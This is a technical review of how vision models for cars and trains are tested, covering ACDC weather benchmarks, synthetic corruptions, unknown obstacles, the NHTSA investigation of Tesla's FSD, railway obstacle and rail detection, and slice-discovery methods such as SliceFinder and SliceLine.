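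An unfamiliar place can lower performance even in perfect weather. American roads have yellow centre lines, and their traffic lights often hang over the junction instead of standing beside it. A network trained in Germany has also learned which things usually appear next to each other there, and that knowledge is less useful elsewhere. The kind of city made little difference within Cityscapes, but nearly all those cities were German and the camera setup was always the same.

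### Real fog, night, rain and snow

To build ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mainly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each recording has only one of four conditions (fog, rain, snow or night), so the foggy drives took place by day and without rain. They chose 1,000 images of each kind of weather and 1,006 of night, all from stretches where the condition was intense. The labels use the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can be scored on ACDC directly.

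People also find such images hard to label, so the researchers drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each image with a clear view of the same spot. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad image. They then used the clear image and the original video to label what they could of the rest and correct mistakes. Labelling an image took 3.3 hours on average, about twice as long as in Cityscapes.

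The second annotation step keeps the hardest-to-see objects in the ground truth, though it probably works better for kerbs and buildings than for people. A pedestrian who was there on the foggy morning is not in the clear image from another day, so the annotator can rely only on the neighbouring video frames.

ACDC also marks the pixels that annotators could label only in the second step, or had to correct then. Sakaridis and colleagues use these marks in a separate score that rewards a model for assigning low confidence where the image doesn't show enough. A car that detects when its view is poor can at least slow down or alert the driver.

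The Cityscapes model from 2021 had a mean IoU (the IoU averaged over all classes) of 38.0% across all conditions. The table shows the scores of later models, all of which learned their classes from Cityscapes. The scores come from the SIFR paper, but FADA's ACDC scores are calculated from its stated difference from SIFR, and CMFormer's BDD100k score is calculated from an average. Mapillary is a large set of street images from many countries.

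| Model | Type | ACDC fog | ACDC snow | ACDC night | BDD100k | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBN (2018) | Older convolutional network | 63.8% | 49.6% | 21.2% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| HGFormer (2023) | Transformer | 69.9% | 68.6% | 52.7% | 53.4% | 66.9% |
| CMFormer (2024) | Transformer | 77.8% | 64.3% | 33.7% | 59.3% | 71.1% |
| FADA (2024) | Built on a large pretrained model | 80.2% | 73.5% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 75.9% |
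| SIFR (2026) | Built on two large pretrained models | 83.7% | 75.3% | 57.9% | 67.6% | 78.5% |

Every model in the table scores worst at night. The ACDC scores reflect Swiss roads and a different camera as well as the weather, but the country and the camera were the same in all four conditions, so they can't explain why scores are so much worse at night than in fog. The camera was outside the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow, but this should, if anything, have favoured the night images.

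Since 2018, the best models have closed about half the gap to a perfect score in fog, snow and night, and a little more than a third of it on BDD100k. Night scores were 42.6 points below fog scores in 2018 and are now 25.8 points below. In rain, IBN scored 50.4% and HGFormer scored 72.0%, while SIFR apparently did not beat FADA.

Large pretrained vision models account for only part of this progress. SIFR is built on CLIP and on DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images. It keeps both models unchanged and trains only the parts that combine their outputs and assign the classes. SIFR scored between 5 and 8 points higher than the better of the two transformers in each column. But HGFormer had already raised the night score from 21.2% to 52.7% without a large pretrained model. CMFormer scored only 33.7% at night a year later, so the transformer design alone does not guarantee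 a good night score.

*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of models that must work on data unlike their training data, reports that the large pretrained models have brought significant progress but that research on them is still at an initial stage. Progress on night images has been slow since then. SIFR came two years after FADA and beat it by half a point.

A difference of half a point is probably too small to separate the two. SIFR's average over BDD100k and Mapillary ranged from 72.0% to 73.0% when its developers changed one internal size setting, and the best previous method averaged 72.0%. They chose and reported the setting that scored best on those same two datasets. "Trained on Cityscapes" also means less than it did in 2018. CLIP and DINOv2 have probably processed many pictures of dark and snowy streets, so SIFR as a whole may have processed similar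 images before, even if it did not learn its classes from them.

### Other countries, and day against night

BDD100k is poorly suited to measuring the effect of darkness on segmentation, although every image has a time-of-day tag. Sakaridis and colleagues report that 40% of its detection images show night, but only 345 of its 10,000 images with pixel labels (about 3%) do. If these are spread evenly, the 1,000 validation images include about 35 night scenes. The annotators also labelled the night images in the same way as the daytime ones, without a clear view of the same place to consult, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the labels for night and bad weather unreliable.

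Only about 13% of the BDD100k images with pixel labels show night, fog, rain or snow, so the scores of Cityscapes models on BDD100k mostly reflect American streets in ordinary daylight. Yet SIFR scores 67.6% on BDD100k, well below its 83.7% in Swiss fog. Unfamiliar streets, cameras and vehicles may lower the score of a model trained in Germany more than fog in a neighbouring country does. Errors in the BDD100k labels could also explain some of the difference, as could rare classes, because a class with few examples in the test set counts as much in the mean as the road does.

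Results on Mapillary can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar place. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes both Mapillary and BDD100k as more varied than Cityscapes in weather and time as well as location. Testing the effect of place alone would require clear daytime images from elsewhere, labelled as carefully as those in Cityscapes.

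BDD100k's detection images are much better for comparing day with night. If the 40% share holds in the validation set, about 4,000 of its 10,000 images were taken at night. A tester would still have to compare similar scenes, because night images with more highways and fewer crowds could hide the effect of darkness. As with RailSem19, the ground truth may also omit people the annotators overlooked, so the measured gap between day and night could be smaller than the real one.

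From its first edition, WildDash has labelled each image with the hazards it contains, such as blur, overexposure or particles in the air, so that testers can slice the benchmark by metadata and compare a model's scores on images with and without a given hazard. The slices in that edition were tiny. Sakaridis and colleagues count 226 labelled images with difficult conditions, of which 10 show fog, 13 night, 13 rain and 26 snow. If a model's scores on single images typically vary by 15 points around their mean, an average over 13 images is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and an average over ACDC's 500 night test images by about 0.7. The second edition of WildDash is considerably larger.

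### Artificial corruptions as a substitute

Collecting and labelling images of real bad weather is slow, so many researchers alter clear images by computer. The original labels stay valid because the street is unchanged. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which add fog or rain to Cityscapes images. A more general set, the Common Corruptions, contains 15 alterations at five strengths each, including snow, frost, fog, compression errors, changes in brightness and contrast, and several kinds of noise and blur.

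In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on artificially corrupted images predict scores in real bad weather. They took many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored each on the Cityscapes validation images with all 15 corruptions at strength 3, since earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong. They then scored the same models on ACDC and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a straight line, so one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the models' ACDC scores that the artificial test accounts for.

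| Artificial test | Real test (ACDC) | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Performance on artificial snow predicts performance in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, possibly because the artificial fog in this set is a cloudy pattern that covers near and distant objects alike, whereas real fog thickens with distance. The corruptions are least predictive for night, which is also the condition in which models do worst. This result is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter and doesn't add the darkness, noise or headlights found in night scenes.

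Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's lowest score on any of the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. They conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather to compare models, though they note that fog and night are exceptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, repeats the analysis in nearly the same words, so it provides little independent confirmation.

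Artificial corruptions can be used to rank models roughly, though part of the correlation between artificial and real scores may simply reflect that newer models are better at everything. More importantly for safety, a correlation does not show how large the loss will be. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50% in artificial snow and 40, 30 and 20% in real snow. The correlation is 1, yet every model scores 30 points lower in real snow. Developers can use the corruptions to discard weak candidates early, but they need images of real fog to determine how well a vehicle's vision system works in fog.

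### Objects that have no class

Bad weather makes familiar things look unfamiliar, but some objects are unfamiliar in any light. A crate that has fallen off a lorry belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A standard segmentation model still has to give each of its pixels one of them. It calculates a score z for each class and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_19)).

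This example uses three classes instead of 19 for simplicity. If a pixel of the crate scores 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for car, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%. The model outputs "road" with apparently good confidence because the formula can only divide the total among the model's classes.

The usual scores don't measure this error. In ACDC, objects outside the 19 classes get a fall-back label that the evaluation ignores. A model that labels the crate as road therefore gets the same IoU as one that doesn't.

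Researchers have built separate benchmarks to test whether a method can find the pixels of objects unknown to the model. Lost and Found, from 2016, shows small obstacles such as crates and tyres lying on the road. Fishyscapes, from 2019, adds images in which a program pasted foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses real photographs of unusual objects. The simplest method scores each pixel as 1 minus the largest share the model assigns to any class. A crate whose largest share is 0.84 gets a score of 0.16, but a pixel on the edge between road and pavement may have shares near one half and score 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch the crate would also flag such pixels along kerbs.

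Models that connect images with text, as CLIP does, can be tested on classes they did not train on, because a tester can give them the class names. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tested such models, trained on only seven Cityscapes classes, on all 19 classes in ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images. Their mean IoU ranged from 36.6% to 44.6%.

CLIPSelf, one of the better models, has a mean of 42.6%, but its scores vary widely by class. It averages 68.3% on road, pavement, buildings, vegetation, sky, people and cars, which appear to be the seven training classes. It averages 27.6% on the other twelve, with riders at only 14.5%.

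The test is in one way easier than detecting lost cargo, because the model receives the names of the classes, whereas nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry. But it is also harder, since labelling a pole as a traffic sign counts as an error even though a car would avoid it either way. The dangerous error is labelling a pole or crate as road, and mean IoU does not show how often that happens.

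### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from cars in use comes from an ongoing investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The software relies on cameras alone, and it steers and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026, lists nine crashes. They killed one person and injured another.

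In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA suspects a defect in the part of FSD that is meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. The alleged defect is separate from the cameras' poor performance in glare. ACDC's confidence score is meant to measure the same ability to detect a degraded view. A poor view is much more dangerous when the software doesn't detect it and the driver doesn't know about it.

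Tesla started work on an update to this part in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA then opened the next stage, an engineering analysis that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six further incidents.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as glare, fog or airborne dust. It notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. The investigation therefore mostly concerns conditions other than night, which is when segmentation models score lowest. Neither ACDC nor the set of 15 corruptions has a category for glare or dust.

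In several of its requests, NHTSA is in effect asking for test results by slice. It wants the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many images with fog, glare or dust were in the training, validation and test data for the component that detects a degraded view, and how many correct and false alarms that component produced. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the on-screen warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

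The nine crashes can't show how much more dangerous FSD is in poor visibility without the distance driven in such conditions. In its letter, the agency asked Tesla for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather. The crash count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes in a uniform way. Missing metadata is therefore a problem for a fleet of millions of cars as well as for test sets.

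NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers, including the details of each crash and the list of software changes. The answers on detection distances and training data were still due on the original date of 12 August. Some of the answers may not be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists.

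## What goes wrong in railway scenes

Darkness and fog affect a train's cameras as much as a car's, but a train has to detect obstacles much earlier. It cannot steer around them, so it can only brake and sound its horn. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance of rail vehicles at about five times that of road vehicles. A pedestrian close enough for a car's camera to detect easily may already be too close for a train to stop.

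### How far ahead a train must detect a person

Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, takes the example of a train at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that brakes at 1 m/s² without any delay. It stops after

v² / (2a) = 36.1² / (2 × 1) = 652 metres.

Each second that the vision system needs to reach a decision adds another 36 metres.

How large a person appears at that distance depends on the camera. The largest images in OSDaR23, a set of railway recordings from Hamburg, are 4,112 pixels wide. Suppose the lens covers 30 degrees from left to right. The focal length in pixels is then 4,112 / (2 × tan 15°) = 7,673, and a person 1.7 metres tall appears

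7,673 × 1.7 / 652 = 20 pixels high

and about 8 pixels wide. The Cityscapes camera would show the same person 6 pixels high. The usual CityPersons scores leave out everyone below 50 pixels, a height that the person reaches in the railway camera at 261 metres. A train that starts to brake there is still travelling at 101 km/h when it arrives.

A lens with a field of view of only 7.5 degrees would make the person 82 pixels high, but the track would leave the frame in the first curve. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (Brucker, Cramariuc et al., 2023) therefore proposes a zoom camera on a rotating mount.

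Late braking is still useful. Tagiew considers a car stranded on the track and assumes its driver can hear the horn from 350 metres. After hearing it, the driver has about 26 seconds to get out if the train brakes and sounds its horn at 652 metres, and 8 seconds if it does so at 261 metres.

Human train drivers can't reliably see a person 652 metres ahead either. In the measurements that Tagiew collected, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the median was below 60 metres, with or without the jacket. A vision system that matches a human driver could therefore still be unable to prevent most collisions at full speed.

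False alarms are also more disruptive than on the road, because many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped completely. Even the strictest setting in the log-average miss rate would allow one false alarm every ten seconds, or 360 per hour. A system could wait for several detections in a row, but a post that looks like a person may look like one in every image. Tagiew proposes plotting the distance at which a system has detected a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour. IoU and average precision score single images and provide neither number.

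Published tests that report results by distance cover a much shorter range. *SynRailObs* (2025) reports an average precision of 69 to 74% for four detectors on obstacles up to 15 metres away, and 42 to 48% at 60 to 75 metres. At the test site, obstacles 70 metres away were smaller than 20 pixels, and few images contained any that far away. *SynRailObs* calls the detectors reliable up to 45 metres. Tagiew's train could stop within that distance only from 34 km/h or less. A camera with a longer lens would extend the range.

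Signals pose the same problem. H, McD and colleagues (2025) note in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* that British drivers should be able to see a signal 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, or 220 to 440 metres away at 125 mph. They trained a detector on OSDaR23 and tried it on their own pictures of green signals 400 metres away, but it produced no valid detection. They blame the small size of the signals and the low resolution of the training images. However, OSDaR23 contains only German signals, so the trial can't show whether the distance or the change of country caused the failure. It was also an informal check, and they don't report how many pictures they used.

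### Rails, switches and the train's own path

A vision system must detect where the track runs to distinguish people standing normally on a platform from an emergency two metres away, with people on the track. The head of a rail is only about 7 centimetres wide, so in images from the camera described above it becomes narrower than a pixel beyond roughly 550 metres.

Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, tested three rail-detection networks trained only on RailSem19. For one score, they cut every rail into short segments. A segment counts as found if a predicted segment lies close enough and points in nearly the same direction. The allowed distance is proportional to the track's width in the image, so it corresponds to about the same real distance near the train and far ahead, except that it never falls below 5 pixels. A second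 score treats each rail as a single line that is either right or wrong. The table gives average precision on the RAIL-BENCH test images.

| Network | Segments within about 5 cm | Segments within about 32 cm | Whole rails, average of five limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINet | 28.3% | 60.2% | 30.5% |
| YOLinO | 44.4% | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| CLRNet | 42.7% | 61.0% | 33.7% |

Even with a tolerance of 32 centimetres, the networks are far from finding every rail without false alarms. Joining segments into complete rails seems even harder. YOLinO detects segments best but whole rails worst, because it predicts only short pieces, which a separate program then has to connect.

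Some of the errors at 5 centimetres may come from the labels. Bätz and colleagues suspect that the two datasets place the line at slightly different positions on the rail head. Further training on RAIL-BENCH raised scores by about 7 points at 5 centimetres but by only 1.5 to 3 at 32 centimetres, which fits this explanation. *Rail Detection* (2023), which presents a faster network and another dataset, also lists crossing rails and unfamiliar scenes as unsolved problems.

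At a switch, the system has to work out which of two tracks the train will take. Each switch has two movable rails, called blades, and the train goes to the side where the blade stands away from the fixed rail next to it. This gap is a few centimetres wide and hard to see from far away. The RailSem19 annotators marked 6,539 switches and could not read the state of 2,491 of them (38%), according to Zendel and colleagues.

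*Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning* (Laurent, 2024) added the train's own path to the RailSem19 labels and trained a network, TEP-Net, to predict it. TEP-Net reached an IoU of 97.5%, but the test omits many of the hardest switches. Laurent left out 583 of the 8,500 images because the viewpoint was very unusual or the path was uncertain, and ended the labelled path wherever the state of a switch was unclear.

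IoU also barely reflects errors on the distant track. On flat ground, the part of a straight track beyond a distance d covers an image area proportional to 1/d². If the bottom edge of the image shows the track 10 metres ahead, everything beyond 63 metres makes up (10/63)² = 2.5% of the track's area in the image. A model that missed all of the track beyond 63 metres could still score 97.5%.

At switches, *TPE-Net* (2023) outputs every path that the train might take, on the grounds that a system can't always locate switches precisely. Laurent objects that this causes false alarms, for example when another train is standing on the branch that the switch has closed off. It is more dangerous, though, for a system to commit to one path and misread the switch, because it will then watch the wrong track and may ignore an obstacle on the track the train is actually taking.

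### Rare classes and faulty labels

RailSem19 has 58,322 labelled rails but only 234 individually outlined people, 172 cars, 11 trucks and 218 buffer stops (the barriers at the end of a track). Its pixel labels have no class for switches and include buffer stops in the "construction" class, so a segmentation score can't be used to tell whether a model misses either.

*RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) used RailSem19 to build a warning system for trams. After an existing detector was trained further on the dataset's boxes, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 72.3% to 81.4% for people, from 68.3% to 80.5% for cars and from 60.0% to 65.1% for trucks. The dataset was split 80/10/10, so the test set would contain only about 23 labelled people, 17 cars and one truck. That is too few to compare the classes, let alone to look for weak slices.

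Another problem is that the boxes cover only people who hide part of a rail, so correctly detecting someone on a platform may count as a false alarm. Fine-tuning may have improved the score partly by teaching the detector to ignore such people.

For segmentation, Valach and Gruber inspected the labels by hand and found many that were misleading, as well as objects that were only partly labelled or not labelled at all. They dropped the classes with the worst labels, including road, terrain and vegetation. The mean IoU was 59.8% with all classes and 65.0% with the remaining eleven. Both figures depend on a clean-up step and on a modified score that ignores patches of up to 144 pixels (12 by 12). Without these, the model with all classes scored 56.3%, slightly below the 57.6% of the original RailSem19 model. Ignoring small patches is reasonable for specks of mislabelled grass, but the score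 could also ignore a person 20 pixels high and 8 wide, who covers fewer than 160 pixels.

Plants on the track provide the clearest case of a weakness caused by labels. RailSem19 labels the space between the rails as track even where grass grows. Bätz and colleagues trained three segmentation models on RailSem19 and on their own images, which do have labels for such plants, and measured the IoU for low vegetation.

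| Model | Training data | Whole image | Between the rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | RailSem19 | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| SegFormer-B2 | RAIL-BENCH | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| Mask2Former | RailSem19 | 42.6% | 3.6% |
| Mask2Former | RAIL-BENCH | 52.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepLabV3+ | RailSem19 | 41.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepLabV3+ | RAIL-BENCH | 52.5% | 39.9% |

All three models were first trained on Cityscapes. After that training, DeepLabV3+ scored 5.9% between the rails. Further training on railway images lowered that score, but raised its score on the whole image from 24.4% to 41.4%. The results between the rails come from only 65 images, but the differences are large. A test on RailSem19's own labels would not have revealed this weakness.

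### Detecting obstacles without pictures of them

Fallen trees, stray animals and people on the track are so rare that recorded train rides show almost none, and staging them on a working line would be dangerous. Even a large collection would not include every possible obstacle. Researchers therefore paste objects into pictures of empty track, or train a model on images of normal track and treat anything else as a possible obstacle. Brucker and colleagues trained a model on normal track and tested it on images with pasted objects.

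The network classifies each pixel as railway or background. It learned "railway" from 26,810 crops of RailSem19 images without obstacles, and "background" from about 1.3 million pictures of other things in ImageNet, a general photo collection. In use, the system receives a mask of the track. If the network classifies part of the masked area as background, something is probably lying on the track.

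The network labels each pixel using only the surrounding patch of 21 by 21 pixels. The patch is small because the training images show only railway between the rails. A network with a wide view learns from them to label anything between two rails as railway, even a small brown box. A 21-pixel patch often doesn't include both rails, so the network has to rely on the texture within the patch.

To test obstacle detection, Brucker and colleagues pasted objects from PascalVOC, another photo collection, into RailSem19 images kept for testing. They smoothed the objects' edges and adjusted brightness, blur and noise to match the scene. The resulting set, FishyRails, has 7,142 images. The detection system smooths the map of suspicious pixels, removes weak responses and takes the centre of what is left. An obstacle counts as found if this centre falls inside its box.

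The results are summarised by two scores, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that the system rates a random obstacle pixel as more suspicious than a random track pixel, so guessing would give 0.5. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The network with the 21-pixel view had an AUROC of 0.926 and an F1 of 0.863. DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network with a wide view, had 0.817 and 0.535. Three other methods, two of which rebuild the image and compare the copy with the original, had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.50. They tended to fail on obstacles that were small or had the colours of the track.

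The narrow view is probably only part of the explanation. Widening it from 21 to 51 pixels lowered the F1 from 0.863 to 0.832, a small loss compared with the gap to DeepLabV3. DeepLabV3 is also a much deeper network, and the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of the view.

A second version of the system generates an obstacle-free copy of the scene and compares it with the original for differences in meaning. It handled grassy track better, but large obstacles hid so much of the rails that generating the copy failed. The simpler version sometimes mistook sand between the rails for an obstacle, because sand there was rare in its training data. Sandy track would thus be a weak slice for false alarms, and a railway line through dunes would have kilometres of such track.

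FishyRails can't show how such a system would perform on a train. The test takes the position of the track from labels, whereas a train would have to calculate it from a map and its own position. At 652 metres, the track is about 19 pixels wide in the example camera, and an error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's direction shifts the mask by 13 pixels. The objects are also limited to PascalVOC classes, which include cows, sofas and bicycles but not rocks or fallen trees. They come from ordinary photographs, as do the ImageNet pictures that the network learned to reject, so the network may partly respond to differences between such photographs and railway video. A real obstacle filmed by the train's camera would not have those differences.

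The scores also don't include a false-alarm rate per hour on empty track. A train may run for years without meeting an obstacle, so whether an operator could use the system would depend largely on this rate.

### Recordings with people near the track

Newer datasets contain more people, some of them in staged emergencies. The table is based on Bätz and colleagues, and on Tagiew and colleagues for the person labels in OSDaR23. A "moment" is one point in time that several sensors recorded together.

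| Dataset | Size | People | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 moments in 45 sequences | 73,421 person labels; some staged scenes | About 154 seconds, all from Hamburg |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Staged dangerous scenes with people and bicycles | One test site |
| OSDaR26 | 15,646 moments in 77 sequences | Labelled as in OSDaR23 | About 29 minutes |
| RAIL-BENCH, objects and rails | 2,500 images | 8,785 person labels | Hand-picked scenes |

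The 73,421 labels in OSDaR23 represent far fewer individuals, because a person gets a new label for each sensor and each moment. The recording vehicle had nine cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance). Someone who stays in view of four sensors for 50 moments adds 200 labels. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes a larger collection of 88.2 minutes, which the infrastructure company DB InfraGO provides only on request.

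Test results can easily look too good when the data covers so few places. The split that Tagiew and colleagues suggest for OSDaR23 puts clips from the same Hamburg stations in both the training and the test data. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) reports similar results on OSDaR23's validation and test data and attributes this to the overlap. In *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025), which labels lidar points instead of pixels, the IoU for buffer stops was 93.86% on validation data that resembled the training data. On the test data it was below 1%, although the IoU for people was still about 78%.

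RAIL-BENCH avoids the overlap by splitting its data by location. Bätz and colleagues tested DINO-DETR, a detector trained on everyday photographs from COCO, before and after fine-tuning it on their railway images.

| Class | Average precision before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5% | 71.2% |
| Train | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| Road vehicle | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Bicycle | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Signal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
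| Catenary pole (carries the overhead wire) | 0.0% | 51.7% |

These scores use an IoU threshold of only 0.5. The detector scored 0% on catenary poles before the extra training because it had no class for them. The gain for people is more informative, since COCO contains many of them. Bätz and colleagues attribute this gain to the different look of railway scenes. Bicycles remained by far the weakest class in the table, though the dataset has comparatively few of them.

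Bätz and colleagues also grouped the objects by size and occlusion, and here they averaged the scores over stricter IoU thresholds as well. The trained detector scored 39.6% on the easy level, which covers objects with a box area of at least 50 by 50 pixels and less than 25% occlusion. It scored 30.4% on the moderate level (at least 30 by 30 pixels, less than 75% occlusion) and 20.8% on the hard level, which includes all objects. With the example camera, a standing person's box falls below the moderate size limit at about 280 metres. People farther away count only on the hard level, where larger objects raise the average, so the score for distant people alone is probably lower than the hard-level score.

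Large models that answer questions about images might recognise obstacles for which a detector has no class. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, on questions about railway images and video clips. In one setting the model received the image alone, and in another a detector first drew labelled boxes on it. Boxes from a general-purpose detector slightly raised two models' scores for understanding the objects, but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 71.2 to 68.1 and InternVL3.5's from 73.3 to 68.9, so wrong boxes can evidently mislead a model.

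The scores of these two models rose to 72.8 and 74.4 with a detector trained on RailSem19. But the image questions use all 8,500 RailSem19 images, so this detector was probably trained on many of the test images. The grading is also not independent, because one Qwen model wrote the questions, another graded the answers, and a third was among the models tested.

In one clip, a bicycle lies across the left rail, but the railway detector reported no objects in any of the 20 frames. The system then instructed the large model to ignore the detector and check for objects itself, and the model found the bicycle. However, the instruction included a warning that the detector often misses "Bicycles, Rocks, Debris".

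## How weak slices are searched for

Researchers found most of the weaknesses described so far by measuring the effect of a cause they already suspected, such as occlusion, darkness or grass between the rails. A slice discovery method instead checks many properties and their combinations, and lists those on which the model fails most.

To search for weak slices, the tester first runs the model and gives every object an error value, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Every object then needs a description, such as "adult, occluded, dark clothing". A program goes through combinations of these properties and ranks the resulting slices. Finally, the tester checks whether the top-ranked slices are real weaknesses, because chance and wrong labels can also produce high error rates. Describing the objects is the hard part with images, because pixels don't list a pedestrian's properties the way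 a bank's customer table lists age and occupation.

### Searching a table of properties

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, presented SliceFinder, a method for data that already has metadata. It compares each slice S with the rest of the data, R, in two ways. A t-test checks whether the gap in error could be due to chance:

t = (m_S − m_R) / √(v_S / n_S + v_R / n_R),

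where m is the mean error, v the variance of the errors and n the number of objects. The effect size measures how large the gap is compared with the spread of the errors:

effect size = √2 × (m_S − m_R) / √(v_S + v_R).

Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians and the model misses 5% of them. It misses 15% of the 500 pedestrians in slice A and 9% of the 3,000 in slice B. The value of t is 6.5 for A and 10.1 for B. Chance rarely produces values above 2, so the model almost certainly does worse on each slice than on the remaining pedestrians. The effect size is 0.36 for A and 0.24 for B. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

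The user sets a minimum effect size, and SliceFinder lists the slices that pass both tests. Slices defined by fewer properties come first, and among those with the same number of properties, larger slices come first. If A and B are each defined by one property, SliceFinder lists B before A at a minimum of 0.2 and only A at 0.3. At 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, it lists neither, although the model misses people in A three times as often as average. The effect size stays low because errors that can only be 0 or 1 vary a lot from one object to the next. Someone testing a pedestrian detector would therefore need to set a low minimum.

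SliceFinder starts with single properties and adds more only to slices that have not yet qualified. If "occluded" qualifies, the program doesn't test "occluded at night". This keeps the list short and easy to read, but it can hide that nearly all the misses in the slice happen at night.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. The resulting slices can't overlap, so if "night" and "occluded" are both weak, the tree may find only one of them. To compare the methods, the researchers planted weak slices in the data by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen groups. The full search recovered the planted slices more accurately than the tree on artificial data, and both did much better than ordinary clustering.

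### SliceLine's score

SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, ranks slices by a single score. In the form that Gannamaneni and colleagues use, it is

score = a (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − a) (|D| − |S|) / |S|,

where e_S is the error rate of the slice, e_D that of the whole test set, and |S| and |D| are their sizes. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The user chooses the weight a, between 0 and 1. The table works the score out for slices A and B.

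| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 500 | 3,000 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 9% |
| (e_S − e_D) / e_D | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| (\|D\| − \|S\|) / \|S\| | 19 | 2.33 |
| Score at a = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Score at a = 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.49 |

A small change in *a* around 0.93 reverses the order. Both rankings are valid, because slice A holds the people the model misses most often, while slice B accounts for more misses in total (270 compared with 75).

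The whole test set always scores 0, so a slice with a negative score ranks below it. At the default a = 0.95, a slice with 5% of the data scores above 0 only if its error rate is more than twice the average. A slice with 1% of the data needs more than 6.2 times the average, which would be a miss rate of 31% here. If the model missed half of all pedestrians, a 1% slice could never score above 0, because even a miss rate of 100% would be only twice the average. The default therefore penalizes rare groups, such as children in the dark, that may matter most to a safety engineer. At a = 0.99, a 1% slice scores above 0 if its error rate is more than twice the average.

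The program scores all single properties first, then pairs, then larger combinations up to a depth the user sets. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single-property slices. The 36 possible pairs of attributes have four combinations of values each, which adds 144 slices for a total of 162. Combinations of three attributes add another 672.

Two features keep larger searches manageable. Adding a property to a slice can never make it larger, so once a slice falls below the minimum size (1% of the data by default), the program can skip every combination that includes all of its properties. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which presents another search method, notes that SliceLine also turns the search into matrix calculations, which computers do very efficiently.

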